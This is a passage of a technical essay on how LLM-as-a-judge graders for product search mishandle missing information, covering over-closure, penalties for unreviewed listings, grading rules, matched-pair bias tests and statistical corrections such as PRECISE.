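| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 | 31 / 7 | 12 / 22 |
| Rule, with a second check | 9 / 42 | 52 / 2 | 17 / 13 |
| Model first describes what the question and text cover | 20 / 14 | 56 / 2 | 13 / 11 |
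| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 25 / 4 | 40 / 2 | 18 / 7 |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" when the answer was unknown more often than they answered "unknown" when the answer was "no". Gemma answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions whose answer was unknown.

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. This describes the instruction to answer "unknown" if in doubt well, since it halved Qwen's over-closure and more than doubled its under-closure. The second check had a similar effect on Qwen but made Gemma over-close more. But the conclusion understates the benefit of combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the prompt that didn't explain the rule, this combination cut the average of the two error rates from 29% to 16% for Qwen, from 39% to 15% for Gemma and from 26% to 10% for Haiku.

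### Texts that don't announce their gaps

The models barely improved on texts that only imply how complete they are. In the pairs with a partial version, some texts contain a sentence such as "this is the complete list", some paraphrase it, some only imply completeness through the kind of source, and some mention a complete source other than the one shown. The table shows how often each model got both versions of a pair right when its prompt included the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

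| Model | Stated | Paraphrased | Implied by the source | Misleading mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95% | 97% | 9% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99% | 99% | 6% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 15% | 76% |

When the source only implied whether its list was complete, the models answered at least 92% of the complete versions correctly but only 7% to 22% of the partial ones. They answered "no" almost every time, whether the list came from a "definitive index" or a "briefing summary". Some of the wording is debatable, since a "system of record" can have gaps and an "activity feed" might include everything, but the models failed mostly on the partial sources, where "unknown" is the safe answer.

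The models did better when the text was complete but too narrow. Without the rule, Haiku got both versions right in 69% of those pairs, compared with 26% of the pairs with a partial version. It seems easier to notice that a list covers the wrong thing than that it is incomplete.

Min and colleagues also looked at where the reasoning went wrong when a model had to describe what the question and the text covered before judging completeness. In 45% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the first mistake was in describing what the text covered. Gemma hardly ever described both correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

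A smaller test used real documents. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" for partial lists of conference papers 67% (Qwen), 28% (Haiku) and 3% (Gemma) of the time. For the "highlights" of drug labels, which include a notice that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug, the figures were 97%, 85% and 100%. The two kinds of document differ in other ways, but the explicit notice probably helps. It isn't always enough, because without the rule Haiku was right about only 19% of the highlights.

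The Etsy judge's material most resembles the partial sources that give no sign of being incomplete. Nothing in the tumbler's text indicated that the program had skipped the menu. The judge's error looks like over-closure, and the CROWN-QA results make it less surprising. But the benchmark can't show how often product judges make this error. Its questions have only two answers, while a relevance judge can choose a middle grade. None of its examples involve products, and its tests didn't include any of the largest current models.

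### The rules that evaluators write

People who write grading instructions have to decide what a judge should do about missing facts, and they disagree. Part of the disagreement comes from how costly they think each error is. Let $p$ be the chance that the product has the requested attribute, $a$ the cost of wrongly accepting it and $r$ the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting is better if

$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

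With a 32% chance of green, accepting makes sense only if a wrong rejection is more than about twice as bad as a wrong acceptance. With a 3% chance, it would have to be about 30 times as bad.

Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) set the strictest rule in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*. Their judge uses a user's history to decide whether a recommended item suits that user, and it must reject the item unless "the evidence is undeniable". They added the rule because language models tend to approve too many items.

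They tested the rule on Coat, a dataset of clothing ratings, by comparing the judge's scores for several recommenders with scores from an unbiased sample of users' ratings. Removing the rule slightly improved the correlation for a measure that only counts approved items, from 0.86 to 0.91. For NDCG, which also depends on the order of the items, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.36. They compared fewer than ten recommenders, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the second change is large. The strict rule seems to have removed loose matches that would have distorted the ranking.

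The drawback is that the rule treats a lack of evidence the same as evidence against an item. In one published explanation, the judge rejected a grey jacket partly because "gray is not represented in the history". But histories in this dataset contain only 14 to 16 items, and someone who chose grey 10% of the time would still have no grey in a 15-item history about 21% of the time. In product search, the rule would reject the green tumbler outright, and it would penalize listings with short descriptions most.

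Human graders at the marketplace Lazada followed a similar rule. In *AutoPKG* (Hongwimol, Shang and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked facts that a model had extracted from listings, such as a product's colour. They made 9,040 judgments using only two labels, correct and incorrect, and had to choose "incorrect" when the evidence was insufficient. That suits a product database, because a false fact stays there and can mislead later steps, while a missing one can be added later. But "incorrect" then covers both false facts and true ones that the listing doesn't support, so a relevance judge trained on labels like these could learn from people to treat missing information as a negative.

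*RecoAtlas* instructs the judge not to treat missing evidence as automatically a contradiction, which protects items with short descriptions. The instructions also forbid the judge to invent specifications, so if a description doesn't give a tumbler's colour, the judge may not assume that it is green or that it isn't. They don't specify what grade to give in that case. The top score requires every item to address a need "clearly", so an unknown colour might still lower the score by a point.

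A lenient rule may also make it harder to tell good systems from bad ones. In one comparison, better search tools raised the share of reference products that the agent found from 8.1% to 11.6%, but the judge's average score stayed at about 0.87 out of 1. The researchers did not vary the rule, so it may not explain why the score stayed the same. The judge could have rated other products as equally suitable.

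### Adding a label for "unknown"

Some scales have a level for products that don't contradict the request. *RAIR* has four levels, and for the query "burgundy dress" it puts a blue dress on the second-lowest because the colour conflicts with the request. The next level up is for partial matches without an explicit conflict, such as a red dress. A tumbler of unknown colour would presumably go there too. It would avoid the penalty for a wrong colour, but the grade wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a product that might match perfectly.

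The Amazon prompt that Divekar and Majumder print has no "unknown" label, but it counts partial matches as relevant, so the tumbler would pass anyway. However, a tumbler known to be pink would also pass.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave missing information a separate label, "unknown". Their judges decide whether a product text supports a claimed attribute. If the text describes a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish" and gives no weight, the colour silver is correct, the colour black is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. Seven older models voted, each with three different prompts, on 12,726 synthetic products in four languages.

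The panel's majority vote identified 94% of the unknown cases and 87% of the incorrect ones. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because experts decided only the 11% of cases in which the vote disagreed with the label from the program that generated the data. The panel also called some values unknown when the text showed they were incorrect, which accounted for about 27% of its 630 errors. A judge that can answer "unknown" may do so in hard cases even when the text settles them.

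These judges handled missing information much better than the models in CROWN-QA, probably because their task was easier. Under the SynthAVE rule, a fact that the text neither states nor contradicts is unknown, so the judge never has to decide whether the text is complete. The rule marks some facts as unknown when a negative would be justified, but few product descriptions claim to be complete, so a shop would lose little.

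The rule is harder to apply to products that come in several versions. "Silver Finish" contradicts black if the listing is for one particular stand. But if the seller also offers the stand in black through a menu, marking black as incorrect is over-closure.

A judge can also look for the missing fact. *TRACE* (2026), a system for filling in product catalogues, has a judge with web access. If a value came from the web and the supplied evidence doesn't address it, the judge searches for the exact product by brand, model number and attribute. A page about that product can confirm or contradict the value. If the judge finds only a similar version or nothing relevant, it marks the value as unverified. It fails such a value only if it finds positive evidence that the claim is wrong or fabricated. The instructions are stricter about a value that cites the shop's own catalogue, which fails if the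 cited text doesn't support it. Searching takes time and money, and a page about a slightly different model could mislead the judge.

Missing facts can also make graders too generous. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026), a study of matching duplicate listings, describes two six-quart Dutch oven listings with nearly identical names.

*Retrieve, Match, Escalate* reports that a human operator and an independent auditor both accepted two pots as the same product. The records didn't mention the material, and neither person had checked the barcode. A software agent then searched the web for the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other was enamelled cast iron. The two people had apparently assumed that the pots didn't differ because they saw no difference.

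### Which missing facts should affect the grade

All of these rules concern facts the judge needs to make its decision. The tumbler's colour is one, because the shopper asked for green. A judge that can't find the colour should record it as unknown and, if possible, have it looked up.

The title of the Freida McFadden listing already answers the query, so the judge does not need the books' reviews to grade it. "Unknown" would therefore be the wrong label, and the missing reviews should not change the grade.

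The same gap can matter for one query and not for another:

| Query | What the judge has | Effect on the relevance grade |
|---|---|---|
| green wine tumbler | No colours, because the program skipped the menu | Colour unknown |
| green wine tumbler | A full list of colours without green | Lower |
| freida mcfadden | The words "no reviews yet" | None |
| freida mcfadden | No review field | None |
| top-rated noodles | The words "no reviews yet" | Lower, since nobody has rated the item |
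| top-rated noodles | No review field | Rating unknown |

Missing reviews would be weak evidence against a match if unreviewed listings were more often mislabelled. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of reviewed listings with an author's name in the title contain someone else's books, compared with 2% of unreviewed ones. The chance that the McFadden listing is a match would then fall from 99% to 98%, which is too small a change to justify moving it from the top label to the middle one.

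## Measuring and reducing the bias in a working judge

An inexpensive matched-pair test can show whether a judge marks down unreviewed listings. Reading the judge's explanations is not enough, because they often omit the cues that changed the verdict.

### A test for review bias

The test uses listings that deserve the top grade, so any lower grade is an error.

1. Collect about 400 listings, each with a query it fully matches. Two people should grade each one with the whole page open, including the menus, and both should call it relevant. Leave out queries like "top-rated noodles", where reviews are part of the request.
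2. Make four versions of each listing: one with 4.8 stars from 900 reviews, one with 2.1 stars from 40, one with the words "no reviews yet", and one with no review field. Any review text should be bland and contain nothing about the queried attribute.
3. Grade every version under two prompts that differ only in whether the instructions and worked examples mention reviews.
4. Grade every input twice without changing anything, to measure how much the judge varies by itself.

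That makes 6,400 grades. Handa and colleagues paid about $8 for a similar number with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the human labels will probably cost far more than the model's grades.

The Freida McFadden case shows why the last two versions are both useful. The judge's explanation included the objection that "no customer reviews are provided", but the study doesn't show whether the judge's input stated that the listing had no reviews or lacked the field.

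Replacing the reviews with equally long text about the shop's packaging creates a placebo version that controls for length. Tapwal and colleagues ran a similar check by attaching credible but uninformative badges to summaries, and the badges changed some judges' verdicts.

A listing that already has the top grade cannot be graded higher, so the main test provides little evidence about whether good reviews raise the grades of bad matches. Adding some partial matches, such as a pink tumbler with 5,000 reviews for a query that asks for green, would help test this.

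### Reading the result

Suppose an engineer compares the 4.8-star version of each listing with the "no reviews yet" version. Of 400 pairs, 52 grades fall when the reviews disappear, 12 rise and 336 stay the same. (All the test results here are invented.) The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the grade changes, is 64/400, or 16%. The net effect is

$$\frac{52-12}{400} = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

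McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a lopsided split. It ignores the 336 unchanged pairs, because they contain no information about direction. If the reviews made no difference, each of the 64 changes would be equally likely to go up or down, like a coin toss. We would expect 32 falls, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64}/2 = 4$. The actual 52 is five standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance:

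$$\frac{(52-12)^2}{52+12} = 25.$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is about 6 to 14 points. Both calculations assume the pairs are independent, so an engineer who took several listings from each query should resample whole queries instead.

The repeated grades provide the noise baseline. If 24 of 400 listings get a different grade the second time, with 13 falls and 11 rises, the judge changes 6% of its grades even when the listing stays the same. The net effect is a fall of half a percentage point. The 12 rises in the main test are about what noise would produce, but the 52 falls are about four times the number expected from noise.

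The direction of the changes matters more than their number. A noisier judge might change 60 of 400 grades on identical inputs, 31 down and 29 up, for a flip rate of 15%. A flip rate of 16% in the main test would then look harmless, but if those 64 changes were 52 down and 12 up, they would still show a 10-point penalty.

The other versions help to explain where a penalty comes from. The table shows the share of listings that get the top grade.

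| Version | Prompt mentions reviews | Prompt does not mention reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 stars from 900 reviews | 92% | 91% |
| 2.1 stars from 40 reviews | 71% | 85% |
| "No reviews yet" | 82% | 88% |
| No review field | 91% | 90% |

In this example, removing the field barely lowers the score, but the words "no reviews yet" lower it by 10 points under the first prompt and 3 under the second, so most of the 10-point penalty comes from combining those words with the first prompt's instruction. The low rating still lowers the score by 6 points under the second prompt, so rewording the prompt would not be enough to remove the bias.

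Smaller effects take more listings to detect. If noise changes 6% of grades, about 125 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, but the same chance of detecting a 3-point effect takes about 800 pairs.

### A test for hidden options

The green tumbler case needs a separate test because its problem was a missing list of colours. The test would use equal numbers of listings that offer the requested option only in a menu and listings that don't offer it at all. It would keep the reviews fixed and vary the list of options.

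| What the judge receives | Correct answer if the seller offers green | Correct answer if the seller does not |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of colours | Match | No match |
| No list | Unknown | Unknown |
| No list, with a note that the program skipped the menu | Unknown | Unknown |

The second group of listings matters because a judge that always assumed the colour was available would grade the first group perfectly whenever it had the list. If the list is missing and the judge answers "no match" without the note but "unknown" with it, the judge can handle missing information when told about it, and the program should add the note. If it answers "no match" both times, the note is not enough. A scale with no "unknown" label can't distinguish these two cases, so the test may need a temporary extra label.

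### Looking for a pattern in old grades

A team that cannot edit listings may still have old human grades to compare with the judge's. Let $h_i$ be the human grade for listing $i$ and $g_i$ the judge's. Let $r_i$ be the star rating and $n_i$ the number of reviews, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the review field is missing and 0 otherwise. The team can fit the regression

$$h_i - g_i = \alpha + \beta_r r_i + \beta_n \ln n_i + \beta_m m_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

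A listing with a missing field has no rating or count, so it gets the average values of $r$ and $\ln n$ from the reviewed listings, and $\beta_m$ then compares it with a typical reviewed listing. If $\beta_m$ is 0.15 on Etsy's scale from −1 to 1, the judge grades such listings 0.15 lower, relative to people, than it grades typical reviewed ones. A negative $\beta_n$ would mean that the judge grades listings with many reviews relatively high. Listings known to have no reviews should get a separate flag, because having no reviews is a different problem from a program failing to collect them.

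These coefficients can be misleading. New listings may also have shorter descriptions, more unusual products or more options hidden in menus, and the regression will attribute the effects of these differences to the missing reviews. The human graders may also have been influenced by the reviews, and the coefficients would then leave out the bias they share with the judge.

$\beta_m$ can be positive even if the judge treats all listings alike, because the grading scale has a top and a bottom. When people give a listing the top grade, the judge can only agree or go lower, so even random mistakes look like a penalty. Suppose the search engine favours products with many reviews. An unreviewed listing must then match the query especially well to reach the first page, so a larger share of the unreviewed listings in the data will deserve the top grade, and random mistakes will lower their grades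 more often.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a fuller version of this regression. Their model, Bridge, assumes that human grades depend on a hidden score $Z^h$, and that the judge's hidden score is

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X.$$

Here $X$ contains features that might affect the judge and people differently. For product search, these could be the rating, the review count and the flag. The researchers work out the probability that the judge gives each label, either directly from its output probabilities or by running it 50 times. They convert those probabilities into $Z^l$, then use the human grades to estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Because the statistical model treats the labels as ordered steps, it handles the ends of the scale better than plain subtraction.

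The researchers tested Bridge on six judges of chatbot answers and found that the judges differed from people in many of the same ways. They warn that the estimates are associations, since nobody edited the answers to see how the judgments would change. Bridge could therefore point to a likely review bias, but a matched-pair test would still have to confirm it.

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which uses a regression to remove the effect of one proxy, answer length, because the benchmark's judge seemed to favour long answers. The method models the judge's verdicts with the difference in length as an input, then predicts the verdicts for answers of equal length. A shop could similarly predict the grade each listing would get with a typical rating and review count.

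But Maia Polo and colleagues found that, answer by answer, judges, including AlpacaEval's main one, valued length less than people did. If people also value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's grades can move them further from human grades. The case for removing review counts is stronger because they are almost never evidence of a match, but a team should still check whether its human graders reacted to them.

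### Correcting the average

A shop that only needs an accurate average can leave the judge as it is and correct the total. Prediction-powered inference does this with a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge's average grade is 0.78 on a large set of results. On a labelled subset, people's average is 0.81 and the judge's is 0.76, so the judge is 0.05 too low there. The corrected average is

$$0.78 + (0.81 - 0.76) = 0.83.$$

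The estimate is higher than the human average of 0.81 because the judge graded the large set 0.02 higher than the subset. The method treats this difference as evidence that the large set has slightly better results.

PRECISE, the system that Divekar and Majumder used at Amazon, adds a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\mu = \lambda \times 0.78 + (0.81 - \lambda \times 0.76).$$

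The estimate is 0.81, the human average, with $\lambda = 0$, and 0.829 with $\lambda = 0.95$, the value in their Amazon results. The correction removes the judge's average error at any weight, so the team can choose the weight that makes the estimate least noisy. With a well-chosen weight, using the judge reduces the noise whenever its grades tend to rise and fall with people's, and a stronger correlation reduces it more.

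PRECISE also has to turn grades of single products into a score for each query. It converts the judge's stated confidence into a probability that each product is relevant, and uses the human labels to adjust these probabilities. It then averages Precision@K over every combination of relevant and irrelevant products, of which there are 16 for four results. For this metric, the result equals the mean of the four probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected Precision@4 is 0.65.

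The gain in precision is modest. On a public set of Amazon queries, 30 labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding 3,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.67, about as much as labelling another 14 queries would.

The correction can also change which system looks best. Amazon's team compared its original search with two ways of rewriting queries, and estimated Precision@4 with partial matches counted as irrelevant. (They shifted the published figures to hide the true values.)

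| Source of the estimate | Original queries | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 human-labelled queries alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Combined by PRECISE | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The judge alone rated the second rewrite slightly higher, while PRECISE rated the first higher. In a live test, the first rewrite raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%. But the human labels alone would have led to the same choice as PRECISE. When partial matches were counted as relevant, PRECISE rated the two rewrites almost equally, at 94.2% and 94.3%. Part of the judge's overestimate in the table comes from its prompt, which instructed it to accept partial matches.

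For yes-or-no grades, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on two error rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of relevant items that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of irrelevant items that it rejects. If it accepts a share $p$ of all items, the true share of relevant items is

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.7$ and $p = 0.78$, the corrected share is 0.80.

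### Why new listings need their own sample

These corrections assume that the judge makes the same errors on the labelled items as on the rest. A change to the search engine can break that assumption. Suppose the judge is 0.04 too low on reviewed listings and 0.24 too low on new ones. If 5% of results are new, the average error is

$$0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.24 = 0.05,$$

which matches the correction above. Now suppose a new ranker fills 30% of its results with new listings. The average error becomes 0.10, so a correction of 0.05 leaves this ranker's score 0.05 too low. The shop might reject it for showing new products, which was its purpose.

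The team should estimate the error separately for new and established listings, then weight the two estimates by each group's actual share of each ranker's results. A random sample of 100 labelled results would include only about five new listings, which is too few. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for new listings would be 0.18 with five of them and 0.03 with 200. Divekar and Majumder leave to future work the case of a catalogue where new products constantly arrive.

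Pinterest samples in a similar way, but divides queries by topic and popularity and samples from each group, as Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*. Together with larger samples, this cut the smallest change that an experiment could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. They report that their judge's scores per query were 0.021 too high on average, but that this error disappeared when they compared two versions of the search engine on the same query. This supports the view that many errors cancel in comparisons. But they break down their published results by query popularity and country, so we can't tell from them whether the errors still cancel when one version returns many more new items.

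### Which remedies fit which error

Nobody appears to have tested whether the common remedies change how a relevance judge treats unreviewed listings. The table lists their likely effects on the two Etsy errors, inferred from how the remedies work and from tests on related problems.

| Remedy | Hidden green option | Penalty for no reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Removing review fields | No help | Probably fixes it, if the prompt also stops mentioning reviews |
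| Separate grades for match and quality | No help | May fix it |
| "Unknown" label | May prevent a false "no" | No help |
| Fuller page evidence | Probably fixes it | No help |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | Helps only if the input includes the option | May fix it, with enough new listings in the training data |
| Several judges | No help if all receive the same text | Little help if they share the penalty |

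Removing the stars and the review count is the simplest of these fixes, because the judge cannot react to numbers it doesn't see. But if the prompt still asks for reviews, the judge may count the missing information against the item, so that instruction has to be removed too. The review text can stay if a program keeps only the sentences that mention the queried attribute. Shop names, prices and bestseller badges may still hint at popularity.

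Giving the judge more evidence from the product page has better experimental support, though for errors other than those about colour. In the AgenticShop benchmark, giving the judge extracted product facts brought its grades much closer to people's. The variant test above would show whether adding the product's options to the evidence reduces colour errors as much.

An "unknown" label works only if the judge recognises that its information is incomplete, which the models tested on CROWN-QA often failed to do. If "unknown" scores zero, the tumbler is still penalised for missing information, so reporting a range or looking up the missing fact is better. The shop could also simplify the scale, since Yu and colleagues found that judges overrated passages less when they had only two labels, relevant and irrelevant. The McFadden listing might pass on such a scale, but a judge could still accept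 unreviewed books less often, and having fewer labels would make that harder to detect.

### Grading match and quality separately

eBay uses separate grades for its shopping chatbot. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, describe three stages:

- The first looks for serious failures, such as a made-up fact or a misunderstood request. Any of these makes the answer Bad.
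- The second identifies what the user wanted, from about 20 types of request, and grades the answer as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent for that type.
- The third checks tone, structure and suggested next steps, but only for answers that are still Excellent. A fault lowers the answer to Acceptable.

eBay's earlier judge gave one score for how well an answer resolved the request. It could mark down a friendly reply to "hey there!" for not completing a task. The new judge classifies the message as small talk and rates the reply Excellent.

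The judge's agreement with people varies by question, so a single combined score would hide its weakness on structure and clarity. Among four people, kappa was 0.61 for the substance of an answer and 0.96 for its structure and clarity. With the judge included, the figures were 0.61 and 0.80. These later figures appear to pool all five graders, so six of the ten pairs are still two people. If we subtract their share, the judge's own agreement with people on structure and clarity is only about 0.56.

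For product search, the first question would be whether the item matches the query, and the second whether it is good. A shop should not copy STARe's final step, though, because the McFadden listing would be graded Excellent as a match, lose a level for having no reviews, and end up with the same middle label as before. The two grades have to stay separate, and it is safer to ask for them in separate prompts and leave reviews out of the first.

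Listing the criteria in one prompt may not be enough to reduce bias. Tapwal and colleagues had small models compare summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. When one prompt listed all these criteria, padding a summary with redundant text shifted 9% to 14% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% under a plain prompt. Padding shifted at most 2% of verdicts when the judge had to write notes with quotations for each criterion first, then score the summaries from those notes alone.

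That prompt also reduced the share of verdicts that changed after the judge learned the true labels, from 76–85% to 5–22%. But without labels, the judge called 82–94% of comparisons a tie under this prompt, which it almost never did under the plain one. Its verdicts may therefore have changed less partly because it often didn't pick a winner. The summaries were nearly equivalent, so a tie was often right, but calling so many ties could be a problem when one item is clearly better. A product judge could copy the useful part of the prompt by first quoting the words that show a match, such as the author's name in the title, and then grading from those quotations.

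A more detailed prompt can help in general. With a five-part rubric, Amazon's recommendation judge became better at recognising a customer's own list. But that test didn't measure sensitivity to reviews, so a team can't assume that a better prompt has removed the penalty.

### Training a judge on human grades

Fine-tuning can teach a model rules that are hard to put in a prompt. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind a recommendation system on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, compares a judge before and after training on human decisions.

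| What the judge checked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred user interests | 67.8% | 76.9% |
| Suggested product tags | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| Explanations of recommendations | 56.8% | 89.8% |

None of these tasks involves grading a product against a query. The training also made the judge stricter about user interests. After training, it accepted 85.8% of the outputs that people accepted, down from 97.8%. A shop that fine-tunes a judge should check whether new listings get a disproportionate share of the extra rejections.

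The Taobao team found that a trained judge becomes less reliable as products, customers and the shop's standards change. At major updates, people grade recent outputs, and the team retrains the judge if it agrees with them less than before. The team also adds older examples of rare labels, because the judge otherwise learns mostly from the common ones. A shop could add older examples of unreviewed listings in the same way.

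Pinterest's judge shows how training could create the problem instead of fixing it. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 800,000 human grades of Pins, the images and links that users save. It agrees with people on 82.9% of labels, compared with 80.8% for an older model that received captions instead of images. But its input includes searches that have led many users to engage with the Pin, and the titles of boards where users saved it. The researchers reasonably treat this text as a description of the content, but a new Pin has little or none of it. The judge may have learned that Pins with little such text tend to be less relevant. Removing the text from established Pins would test this.

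### Why several judges may share the bias

OptAgent averages the outputs of five copies of one model at temperatures from 0 to 1. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the model's underlying biases in place. The reason is that temperature changes how often less likely words appear, but not which word is most likely, because the program running the model divides each possible next word's score by the same temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities.

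Suppose the choice is between the top label and the middle one, and the missing reviews have put the middle label's score ahead by 0.5. The chance of the middle label is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5/T}}.$$

| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the middle label | 100% | 88% | 73% | 66% | 62% |

The average across the five copies is 78%. The mixture is more biased than five copies at temperature 1 would be, because low temperatures exaggerate a small preference. In practice, the Etsy judge writes its summary before the label, so a different summary can lead to a different label. But all five copies use the same model and prompt, so their summaries are likely to contain the same objections.

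Judges from different companies differ more from one another, but they may still share a bias. If three judges penalise missing reviews by 10, 7 and 3 points, averaging their scores leaves a penalty of 6.7 points, more than twice that of the least biased judge. It makes more sense to run the matched-pair test on each judge and keep the least biased one, provided its scores also agree well with people's.

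### Checking a fix

After any change, the team should repeat the test on listings it did not use to choose the fix. The test should also include irrelevant items, because a judge that accepts everything would show no review bias.

A result that is no longer statistically significant doesn't prove the penalty is gone. If 12 of 400 grades fall and 12 rise, the net effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to +2.4 points. A team comparing two versions of a ranker that differ by one point would need more than 400 pairs. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the program that collects the listings changes.
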